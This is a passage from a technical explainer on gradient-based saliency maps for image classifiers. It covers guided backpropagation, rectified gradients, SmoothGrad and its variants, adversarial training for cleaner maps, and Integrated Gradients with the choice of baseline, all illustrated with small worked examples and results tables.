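Training breaks the assumption of random weights. The researchers argue that trained filters respond mainly to edges and certain other patterns, so the network filters out the remaining patches and the map recovers only part of the image. They add that backpropagating from any unit in the first fully connected layer of VGG16 gives nearly the same picture, so the map barely depends on which class score is used. As evidence, they note that the weights into two randomly chosen units have similar histograms. But two units can have similar histograms and quite different weights, so for trained networks the argument depends on experiments.

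### Random networks and switched classes

Nie and colleagues tested saliency methods on networks with random weights, using a photograph of a tabby. In a network with one convolutional layer of 256 filters, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat. Adding max-pooling made the deconvolutional map recognisable too. In a random VGG16, guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional method both reproduced the photograph's fine detail, while the plain gradient map was noise. Because a random network has learned nothing about cats, a clear cat in either method's map is not evidence that the classifier has recognised one.

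The researchers took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, made maps of two randomly chosen class scores for each, and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for either altered rule, both in a trained VGG16 and in one with random weights. A large distance shows only that a map depends on the class, and two noisy maps will be far apart anyway. A very small distance is more informative, because a map that looks the same for every class cannot explain why the network chose one of them.

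They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the trained VGG16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed markedly, but the guided and deconvolutional maps stayed almost the same, as one would expect of maps that mostly copy the input.

Guided backpropagation copies the image only partly. Its maps looked similar to the output of a simple edge detector but left out some of the background, and Nie and colleagues traced this filtering to the trained convolutional layers. The sharpness of the maps also depends on the network. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes guided maps of a ResNet34 as only slightly sharper than plain ones, and Nie and colleagues saw grid-like textures in maps of a ResNet50. They suspected that the network's skip connections caused the textures, though its strided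 single-pixel filters could also be responsible.

### Rectified gradients

Kim and colleagues designed their rule around their hypothesis that the noise comes from irrelevant features passing through the ReLUs. If grass in the background activates a unit, gradient can flow back to the grass, and repeated multiplication through the layers can make a faint signal bright.

To test this, they outlined the object in 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, then switched off either the object's or the background's internal activations in random order. They tracked the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Removing object activations reduced this difference more. Yet in pictures of the network's internal layers, background features seemed to pass through about as often as object features. Their account depends most on this second observation,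 which they based on looking at examples and left to later work to measure.

To fix this, they stop weak contributions at every layer. A unit's importance is its activation times its backward signal, and the threshold $\tau$ is the $q$th percentile of these products within the layer. They set $q$ to 98 for most comparisons, so only the top 2% of units pass the signal down. At the pixels, they multiply the signal by the pixel values and discard negative results.

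A small example from the paper explains why the rule uses the product. Suppose that

$$f = a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4$$

and the activations are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The largest activation is $a_1$, but it adds only 3 to the output. The largest gradient belongs to $a_4$, which adds nothing because it is zero. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so the rule picks $a_2$, the unit that raises the output most.

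With $\tau = 0$, the result is the same as guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, again without the negative values. Kim and colleagues found that any $q$ between about 20 and 80 gives nearly the same map, because most activations are zero, which makes the threshold zero too. For photographs of cabbage butterflies, a $q$ between 80 and 90 kept the insect along with nearby flowers or grass, and a $q$ above 95 kept only the spots on the wings.

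They compared the method with others on CIFAR-10 by blanking out pixels and retraining the network. If a map is good, blanking the pixels it ranks highest should hurt the new network's accuracy, and blanking those it ranks lowest should not. The scores below summarise accuracy over five amounts of blanking, with three networks trained for each, and lower is better in both columns:

| Method | Highest-ranked pixels blanked | Lowest-ranked pixels blanked |
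|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient map | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Rectified gradients | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

Rectified gradients did best in both columns. In the first, multiplying the plain gradient by the input did almost as well, so the threshold adds little there. The second column is better evidence for the threshold, because it shows that the network can do without the pixels the method discards.

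Rectified gradients also put less weight on the background and produced smoother maps. When the researchers repeated their random-corner experiment, a variant of the method assigned the least importance to the corner. To test whether any sparse map would do as well, they reduced the other methods' finished maps to a similar sparsity, and rectified gradients still did better.

### Whether the threshold escapes the objection

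Kim and colleagues argue that rectified gradients avoid image recovery because the product of activation and signal does not follow a Gaussian distribution and the threshold varies from layer to layer. Because of these differences, the 2018 proof does not cover the method, but the method could still recover the image. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proves that it does so in a random network with one hidden layer. The proof requires many filters and weights with no preferred direction, but the weights need not be Gaussian. It covers a family of rules that delete negative contributions, including guided backpropagation.

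Kim and colleagues offered evidence from a trained network. When a tiny alteration to a photograph changed the predicted class, their maps often changed too, though for some images they did not. But altering the photograph also changes which units are active, so a map can change even if it doesn't depend on the class score.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) ran a cleaner test in *When Explanations Lie*. They kept each photograph fixed and changed the class score being explained, using 200 images and networks that included VGG16 and ResNet50. The maps from the deconvolutional rule, the guided rule and rectified gradients with $q$ at 98 were almost identical whichever class score was used. Randomizing the weights in the later layers also barely changed the maps from these three methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses guided backpropagation as its example of this failure.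 These results suggest that the threshold in rectified gradients makes the map sparser without tying it to the class.

Sixt and colleagues also explain how a backward pass can lose the class. Their proof concerns a related rule that passes down only positive contributions, which appears in one form of a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. Each layer then multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. Suppose that every layer uses

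$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that two classes start with the signals $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. After one layer the signals are $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, after two they are $(5, 4)$ and $(4, 5)$, and after three $(14, 13)$ and $(13, 14)$. They began at right angles and now point almost the same way. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the relevance maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable.

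The proof does not extend to the three ReLU rules, because they apply a further ReLU or threshold to the signal. But in experiments, two random signals fed in near the top of the network also became almost parallel as they passed down through it. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed because the standard datasets mostly show one object per photograph, so there is rarely a chance to see a map highlight the dog when it should highlight the cat. They also point out that these maps tend to trace contours, whereas other research had found that convolutional networks rely more on texture.

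Zheng and colleagues are less critical of such maps. They think people misread them as scores for individual pixels, when the maps show which information from the input reached the decision. That would fit the finding that trained convolutional layers filter out part of the background. Even so, if a classifier calls a bee eater a lorikeet, the map for "lorikeet" will probably look much like the map for "bee eater", so comparing them won't help the user understand why the network chose the wrong class.

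## Smoothing the gradient by averaging or by training

SmoothGrad averages ordinary gradients over many noisy copies of an image, without changing the backward pass. If the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look the same, this average should be more informative than the gradient for any one of them.

Smilkov and colleagues illustrated the fluctuation with a single pixel. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with added random noise, too faint for a person to notice. At each step they recorded the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values, divided by the largest entry in the whole gradient to check that the changes were not negligible. The three derivatives changed a great deal, even though the classifier labelled every image correctly. This example covers one pixel in one photograph, so it shows that the fluctuation exists but not how much of the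 speckle it causes.

### Averaging over noisy copies

The procedure is short:

1. Add a random number to every value in the image, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score for this noisy copy.
3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are $n$ gradients.
4. Average them, pixel by pixel.

If $g(x)$ is the gradient of the class score at image $x$, the result is

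$$\bar{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values, though the best noise level varies from image to image. On a scale from 0 to 255, the recommended range is roughly 26 to 51, which makes a photograph visibly grainy. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, saw an example map from another network settle at about 50 to 70 copies. Using 50 copies takes 50 backward passes instead of one.

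SmoothGrad averages the maps of noisy copies of an image, whereas the frequency filter of Muzellec and colleagues smooths across neighbouring pixels of a single map, so the two remove different things. Noise changes which value in a pooling window is the largest, so averaging spreads out the pattern that max-pooling leaves in the gradient. Averaging doesn't change the checkerboard in Herdt and colleagues' small example of a strided filter, because that filter's gradient is the same for every image.

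Blurring the finished map takes much less computation than SmoothGrad and can work better. The 2023 study *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* compared the two on grids of several images, where a good map for a class should highlight the cell containing that class. It applied each to two methods that multiply gradients by pixel values. SmoothGrad used 15 noisy copies per image and the best of several noise levels between 1% and 30%, but blurring located the class better in all but one of the comparisons.

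In the original evaluation of SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no correct maps to compare them with. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the plain gradient map or Integrated Gradients, with the bright pixels on the object rather than the background. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps for some photographs but tended to fail when the background was uniform, which is where SmoothGrad helped most. For photographs of two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they also subtracted one class's map from the other's. SmoothGrad seemed to separate the objects best and guided backpropagation worst, which is expected because guided backpropagation's maps barely depend on the class.

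These judgements are based on whether a map matches what a person sees in the photograph, so a faithful map of the classifier that relies on snow would have been rated poorly.

### When the fluctuation is noise

A classifier with a single pixel, between 0 for black and 1 for white, shows what averaging removes. Let its class score be

$$S(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$$

The score rises steadily with brightness, with a small ripple on top. Its gradient is

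$$S'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(50x)$$

which swings between −4 and 6. The ripple never moves the score by more than 0.1, but it is so steep that it swamps the slope of 1 in the gradient.

Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise multiplies the cosine term by $e^{-(50\sigma)^2/2}$ and leaves the constant slope of 1 unchanged. With $\sigma = 0.05$ the factor is about 0.044, so the swing falls from 5 to about 0.22. The noise has to be wide enough for this to work, since with $\sigma = 0.01$ the swing would still be 4.4.

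Whether the ripple was noise depends on what you want to know. Changing the pixel from black to white raises the score by 0.97, which the smoothed gradient predicts well. The plain gradient could have predicted almost any change, including a large fall. But suppose a rival class has a constant score of 0.5 and the pixel brightens from 0.47 to 0.53. This raises the original class's score from 0.37 to 0.63 and changes the label, while the smoothed gradient predicts a rise of only about 0.07. A smoothed map would therefore hide the ripple that changed the label.

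The main practical concern is adversarial images, which depend on such tiny changes. It is harder to know whether the noise matters for ordinary photographs, because nobody can write a real network's score as a slope plus a ripple. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad to clean up its own maps, states that it is still uncertain whether the noise encodes features the network has learned.

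SmoothGrad also may not work by averaging out fluctuations in the gradient. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found that noise of 10% to 20% can push images across the decision boundary and significantly lowers the classifier's accuracy. Some of the averaged gradients therefore come from images that the classifier would label differently. They suspect this helps, because the score is steepest near the boundary and the gradients there carry the strongest signal.

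Smilkov and colleagues demonstrated the fluctuation with imperceptible noise but recommend much stronger noise for the method, so their demonstration does not rule this out. They acknowledged that the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

### The gradient of a smoothed score

Whatever the reason for its clean pictures, the average has an exact meaning. Define a smoothed score as the average score over all noisy copies of an image:

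$$\tilde{S}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[S(x + \varepsilon)\right]$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

$$\nabla \tilde{S}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\nabla S(x + \varepsilon)\right]$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives mild conditions for this: the score must be integrable and its gradient must not grow too fast. In the one-pixel example, the smoothed score is $x + 0.0044\sin(50x)$, and its derivative is the smoothed gradient from before. With enough copies, SmoothGrad therefore describes $\tilde{S}$ faithfully, but it describes $S$ faithfully only to the extent that the two behave alike. Mehrpanah and colleagues accordingly count it among the methods that explain a smoother surrogate of the network.

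With 50 copies, the map is only an estimate of the true average. In the one-pixel example, individual gradients scatter around their average with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so an average of 50 has a typical error of 0.5, more than twice the swing that remains after smoothing. Cutting the error to 0.05 would take 5,000 copies. A viewer may see no change beyond 50 copies even though the values are still changing.

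Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, avoid this sampling with SmoothDiff, which calculates expected derivatives at the network's nonlinear steps, where the fluctuation arises. For example, a ReLU with an input of −0.5 has a derivative of zero. If noise in the image gives that input a standard deviation of 1, the ReLU is on in 31% of the noisy copies, so its expected derivative is 0.31, which can be calculated without sampling. Hill and colleagues report that SmoothDiff is more than a hundred times faster than SmoothGrad. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also replaces repeated sampling with a formula, which softens on-off decisions in the network, and finds it useful to combine this with SmoothGrad.

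Zhou and colleagues point to a different defect, which averaging more copies would not fix. Gaussian noise pushes some pixel values outside their valid range. When 20% noise was added to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside that range, so the smoothed score averages over inputs that are not valid images.

Their remedy, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level:

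$$\sigma_i = \frac{d_i}{\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{erfinv}\left(\frac{1+c}{2}\right)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the pixel's distance from the nearer limit, erfinv is the inverse of the error function, and $c$ is a confidence level, set to 0.95, which makes the denominator about 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.9 gets a $\sigma$ of 0.045 and leaves the range in just over 1% of copies. With SmoothGrad's $\sigma$ of 0.2, it would do so in 31%. A mid-grey pixel gets a $\sigma$ of 0.22, and a purely black or white pixel gets no noise.

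Zhou and colleagues report that AdaptGrad removes almost all the noise from the maps. Two of their four measures, sparseness and entropy, describe only the map, so a good result on them is not evidence that the map reflects the classifier more accurately.

### Absolute values, squares and variances

The identity holds only if the gradients keep their signs until after the averaging. Smilkov and colleagues' formula averages signed gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* writes SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average, and notes that this version is no longer the gradient of a smoothed score. Taking absolute values first makes a large difference because it prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling.

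Squared SmoothGrad averages the squares of the gradients, while VarGrad takes their variance and so highlights pixels whose gradient is unstable. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents both as ways to reduce noise in the map. This seems odd at first, since VarGrad measures the fluctuation that SmoothGrad tries to remove.

Suppose that a score depends on two pixels:

$$S(a, b) = 3a + b + 0.1\sin(50b)$$

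Pixel $a$ has a steady slope of 3, while $b$ has a slope of 1 and the ripple. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and plenty of copies, the methods give approximately these values:

| | Pixel $a$ | Pixel $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Signed average | 3 | 1 |
| Average of absolute values | 3 | 3.2 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 9 | 13.5 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 12.5 |

The signed average makes $a$ three times as important as $b$. The other three put $b$ first, and $a$ is black in VarGrad's map, although changing $a$ from 0 to 1 would move the score three times as far as the same change to $b$. The mean square equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so squared SmoothGrad mixes the steady slope with the instability. Its map can still look clean because squaring makes bright pixels stand out more and dims the rest. Only tests on real classifiers can show whether instability is a sign of importance in them.

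### Noise in the weights

Bykov and colleagues proposed to leave the image alone and disturb the network. Their method, NoiseGrad, multiplies every weight by its own random number close to 1, computes the gradient, repeats this with new random numbers and averages:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g(x;\, W \cdot \eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma^2 I)$$

If SmoothGrad works by moving the image towards the decision boundary, then moving the boundary towards the image by adding noise to the network's weights should work too. Bykov and colleagues therefore choose the noise level $\sigma$ by its effect on accuracy, raising it until the network loses about 5% of its advantage over guessing. For a network with ten classes, accuracy would fall from 92% to about 88%. They found that ten noisy networks were enough. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the image, at half the usual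 level for each.

They tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photographs. The background had no connection with the digit, so the evidence for the label had to lie at or near the digit. These are averages over 256 images:

| | Plain gradient map | SmoothGrad | NoiseGrad | FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation on the digit (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
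| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.341 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| Change in the map under small image changes (lower is better) | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Sparseness (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Noise clearly made the maps more stable and better at locating the digit. It only slightly improved their faithfulness, which here means agreement with how the score responds when pixels change, and for SmoothGrad the gain was almost zero. The faithfulness scores also had a spread of about 0.15, far larger than any difference between methods.

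NoiseGrad takes more computation than SmoothGrad because a network usually has many more weights than an image has pixels. Judging by eye, Zhou and colleagues thought it did not improve the maps much, whereas Bykov and colleagues found its maps crisper than SmoothGrad's and pointed to a dog whose nose and eyes showed up only with weight noise. A NoiseGrad map is averaged over copies of the network damaged by noise in their weights, none of which made the prediction.

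### Changing the network itself

Researchers can also train a network so that its plain gradient map is clean. The map is then an exact gradient, computed without a surrogate or sampling, but it comes from a network with different weights from the original and possibly different mistakes. If a hospital uses one classifier and explains its decisions with maps from a smoother, retrained one, the maps may look excellent and still give the wrong reasons. These maps describe the classifier in use only if the hospital switches to the retrained network and accepts its accuracy.

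The simplest of these changes is to add noise to the training images. Smilkov and colleagues tried this with an MNIST network and with Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. Judged by eye, the maps from both were cleaner, and applying SmoothGrad to the retrained networks gave the most coherent maps. This makes sense, because training a network to give the right label for every noisy copy of an image discourages large changes in its score between copies. Smilkov and colleagues also suggested penalising large derivatives during training, or large differences between the derivatives of neighbouring pixels.

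Smoother activation functions limit how quickly the gradient can change. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound for a network with a single unit, whose score is $H(w \cdot x)$. The gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$, and between two images $x$ and $x'$ it changes by at most

$$\sup_z |H''(z)| \; \lVert w \rVert^2 \; \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

The first factor is the greatest curvature of the activation function. A ReLU has a sharp corner where its derivative jumps from 0 to 1, so no such bound exists for it. For the smooth version of ReLU that Mehrpanah and colleagues used, the greatest curvature is $\beta/4$, so reducing $\beta$ from 10 to 1 tightens the bound tenfold if the weights stay the same. This fits their finding that gradient maps had less fine detail at smaller values of $\beta$. The bound also depends on the size of the weights, which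 training can change. The proof does not cover real networks, which have many layers.

### Adversarial training with a smoothing layer

Adversarial training is a more demanding form of training with noise. For each training image, software searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

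Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on an image with label $y$, and $\epsilon$ is the maximum change allowed to any pixel value. The purpose of this training is to make the network hard to fool, but several groups had already noticed that it also produces cleaner maps.

In a March 2026 paper, Bhusal and colleagues studied this side effect and a way to strengthen it. They added a small block after the first layers of the network. The block blurs each internal feature map with a 3×3 Gaussian filter, recombines the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps. The block is part of the network during both training and use.

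They trained three networks for each of three datasets: one normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with the smoothing block. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small grey pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, and Imagenette. The accuracies show what the cleaner maps cost:

| | Normal training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, unaltered images | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
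| Fashion-MNIST, under attack | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Imagenette, unaltered images | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Imagenette, under attack | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |

On the first two datasets, the networks lost about ten percentage points of accuracy on unattacked images and became much harder to fool. On Imagenette, the dataset closest to ordinary photographs, the smoothed network lost almost 30 points and still misclassified most attacked images.

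Bhusal and colleagues compared the maps on 1,000 test images per dataset that all three networks had classified correctly. They measured two kinds of stability. For input-side stability, they added Gaussian noise to an image without changing its label and compared the maps from before and after. Normal training produced the least stable maps on every dataset. Adversarial training produced more stable maps, and the smoothing block increased stability further, most of all on Imagenette.

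Output-side stability relates the change in the map to the change in the class scores:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \left(\phi(x) - \phi(x')\right) / \phi(x) \right\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert,\; \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the map, $z$ is the list of class scores, $x'$ ranges over slightly altered images with the same predicted label, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A high value means that the map can change a lot while the scores hardly move. These are the results for the plain gradient map, together with its sparsity, which is 1 when all the importance falls on a single value:

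| | Normal training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST, output-side instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, output-side instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette, sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Imagenette, output-side instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

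Adversarial training made the maps sparser but less stable by this second measure, which Bhusal and colleagues present as a trade-off. The smoothing block recovered some of the lost stability, though a negligible amount on CIFAR-10, and the value remained worse than that of normal training in all three cases. A mean or median filter did better on Imagenette, lowering the value to about 2.5, below that of normal training, but neither beat the Gaussian filter on CIFAR-10.

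Some of the trade-off may come from the measure, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores. Adversarial training aims to keep those scores steady. Suppose that altering an image changes the map by 10% and the scores by 0.5, a ratio of 0.2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 8% and 0.2, the ratio doubles to 0.4, even though the map changes less. A sparse map also has many values close to zero, for which even a tiny change is large in relative terms.

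The researchers also removed the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's performance fell. Plain gradient maps scored about the same under all three kinds of training on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (between 0.20 and 0.24, where higher is better). On Imagenette, the smoothing block raised the score from 0.13 to 0.19. Because this test compares each map with the network it came from, a higher score for the smoothed network does not mean that its map explains the normally trained network better.

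Finally, 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They saw a map from each of the three networks, without knowing which was which, and scored two statements from 1 to 5: that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it led them to trust the classification.

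| | Normal training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarial one, and 15% chose the normal one. They often said the normal maps were too noisy and the adversarial ones were sharper but incomplete.

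Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the gain in trust, since the smoothing block added only 0.06. Even the best average trust rating is barely above the middle of the scale. The students gave the least trust to the network that was most accurate on unaltered images, which led the other two by about ten percentage points on both datasets. Someone who expects attacks might reasonably prefer the other two, but the students were judging the maps, and they could not have learned from a clean map how often its network was wrong.

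## Multiplying gradients by pixel or feature values

Averaging and retraining change the gradient, but the resulting maps still measure sensitivity. Other methods multiply the gradient by pixel or feature values to estimate how much of the class score each part of the image accounts for. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients do this at the pixels. Grad-CAM does it at a deep layer of the network and produces a very different kind of map.

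### Gradient × input

The multiplication is easiest to justify for a linear classifier, whose score is

$$S = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

In a linear model, the gradient for pixel $i$ is its weight $w_i$. The pixel adds $w_i x_i$ to the score, so setting it to zero lowers the score by that amount. Smilkov and colleagues therefore think it sensible to treat the product as the pixel's contribution. A pixel with a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.3, while a pixel with a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9 contributes 0.9, even though the score is less sensitive to the second pixel.

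This no longer holds once the network has ReLUs and constants. Take the two-pixel network from the discussion of the plain gradient map:

$$S = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)$$

At $(0.8, 0.6)$ the score is 0.5 and the gradient is $(2, -1)$. Multiplying each pixel value by its gradient gives 1.6 and −0.6, which add up to 1.0, twice the score. The difference comes from the constant −0.5 in the second unit, which does not depend on either pixel. Blacking out the first pixel lowers the score by only 0.4, although its product is 1.6.

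Multiplying by the pixel values also tends to make a map simpler and sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the photograph. Suppose the gradient is 0.5 at four neighbouring pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1. The products are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the map has a sharp edge where the photograph has one, even though the gradient is the same at all four pixels.

If a pixel's value is zero, multiplying the gradient by it always gives zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if zero means black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball, even when the classifier labels it correctly. If zero meant white, the map could never highlight the background.

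### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Gradient × input also fails when the score has levelled off. Consider a classifier with one pixel:

$$S(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The score rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$, the gradient and its product with the input are both 0, even though the pixel has raised the score by 1. SmoothGrad wouldn't help much, because with a noise level of 0.2, hardly any noisy copies would fall below 1, where the gradient is nonzero.

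Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to motivate Integrated Gradients. The method starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, and moves in a straight line to the input $x$, collecting gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a black baseline, the images along this line are darker copies of the photograph. In the one-pixel example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the increase in the score.

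Software approximates the integral with a sum over equally spaced steps. In this example, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total to within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking this for each image.

For the two-pixel network, Integrated Gradients along the path from black to $(0.8, 0.6)$ assigns 1.6 to the first pixel and −1.1 to the second, which add up to the score of 0.5. Gradient × input assigns −0.6 to the second pixel. The two methods differ because the second unit is off for the first five sixths of the path, where the derivative with respect to the second pixel is −2 rather than −1.

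The two methods disagree because of the constant inside that unit. In a ReLU network without constants, darkening the whole photograph scales every internal number by the same factor, so the same units stay on and the gradient doesn't change. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline then gives exactly the same map of the class score as gradient × input, but takes hundreds of times as much computation.

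### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by its mathematical properties because they did not trust the available tests. If removing the highlighted pixels barely changes the score, the map may be wrong, the classifier may be behaving oddly, or the altered image may be too unnatural to be informative. They could not find a test that separated these possibilities. Integrated Gradients satisfies the following axioms:

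- **Completeness:** the values of all pixels add up to the score of the input minus the score of the baseline.
- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in only one pixel and have different scores, that pixel has a nonzero value. This follows from completeness.
- **Dummy:** a pixel that never affects the score has a value of zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every possible input have the same map, however differently their layers are built.
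- **Linearity:** if a score is a weighted sum of two networks' scores, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two pixels never changes the score, and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they have equal values in the map.

The plain gradient and gradient × input fail the sensitivity axiom, as the saturated pixel shows. Guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network also fail it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation among those that do not.

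Implementation invariance applies only to the output that the map explains, so two networks that output identical probabilities can still have different maps of the class score.

The case for integrated gradients rests on a uniqueness result. A theorem from the economics of cost sharing shows that any method that always satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance must integrate gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the straight line, which integrated gradients uses, is the only single path that always preserves symmetry.

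Averaging over several paths, however, can satisfy the same axioms and give a different answer. For example, the score might be the smaller of two pixel values, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients then credits the whole score of 1 to the first pixel. The Shapley-Shubik method, which changes one pixel at a time and averages over every order, credits each pixel with a half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two methods' answers is somewhat subjective.

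Completeness also does not guarantee that each value is correct. In the two-pixel network, Integrated Gradients gives the first pixel 1.6, the same value as gradient × input and four times the effect of blacking that pixel out. The axioms rule out certain errors in how a method divides up the score, but a map can satisfy all of them and still be a poor guide to how the score changes when part of the image is removed.

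### Which baseline image

Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline, so a pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of zero. If the image shows a black ball on a white background, a black baseline hides the ball in the saliency map. A white baseline allows the ball to appear but hides the background.

The baseline can even change the sign of a pixel's contribution. Suppose a dark pixel with a value of 0.1 has a weight of 1 in a linear score. It contributes 0.1 relative to a black baseline (0) and −0.9 relative to a white one (1). Both values are correct because they measure the change from different baselines.

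Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The map highlighted a few spots that looked like lesions, with positive values around their edges and negative values inside, and they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. However, they used a black baseline, and a different baseline might have changed the sign inside the lesions.

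"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline image with a score near zero and no visible content. A low score alone is not enough, since someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. A map of an elephant photograph made with this baseline would contain traces of the microscope. A black image and random noise both meet the two conditions, but the black image may give cleaner edges.

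*Expected gradients* avoids a single arbitrary choice by drawing baselines from the training images and averaging the results:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $x'$ is a random training image and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The values now add up to the input's score minus the average score of the training images. A black ball can appear in the map because most training photographs are not black in the same place.

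The drawback is that features common in the training images count for little. Suppose a hospital tag makes one pixel white in 90% of the training X-rays and black in the rest. If the score is linear with a weight of 1 on that pixel, a white pixel contributes 1 compared with a black baseline but only 0.1 compared with the average training image. A user looking for spurious cues could easily overlook the tag. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that every study report its baseline, because an attribution has no clear meaning without one.

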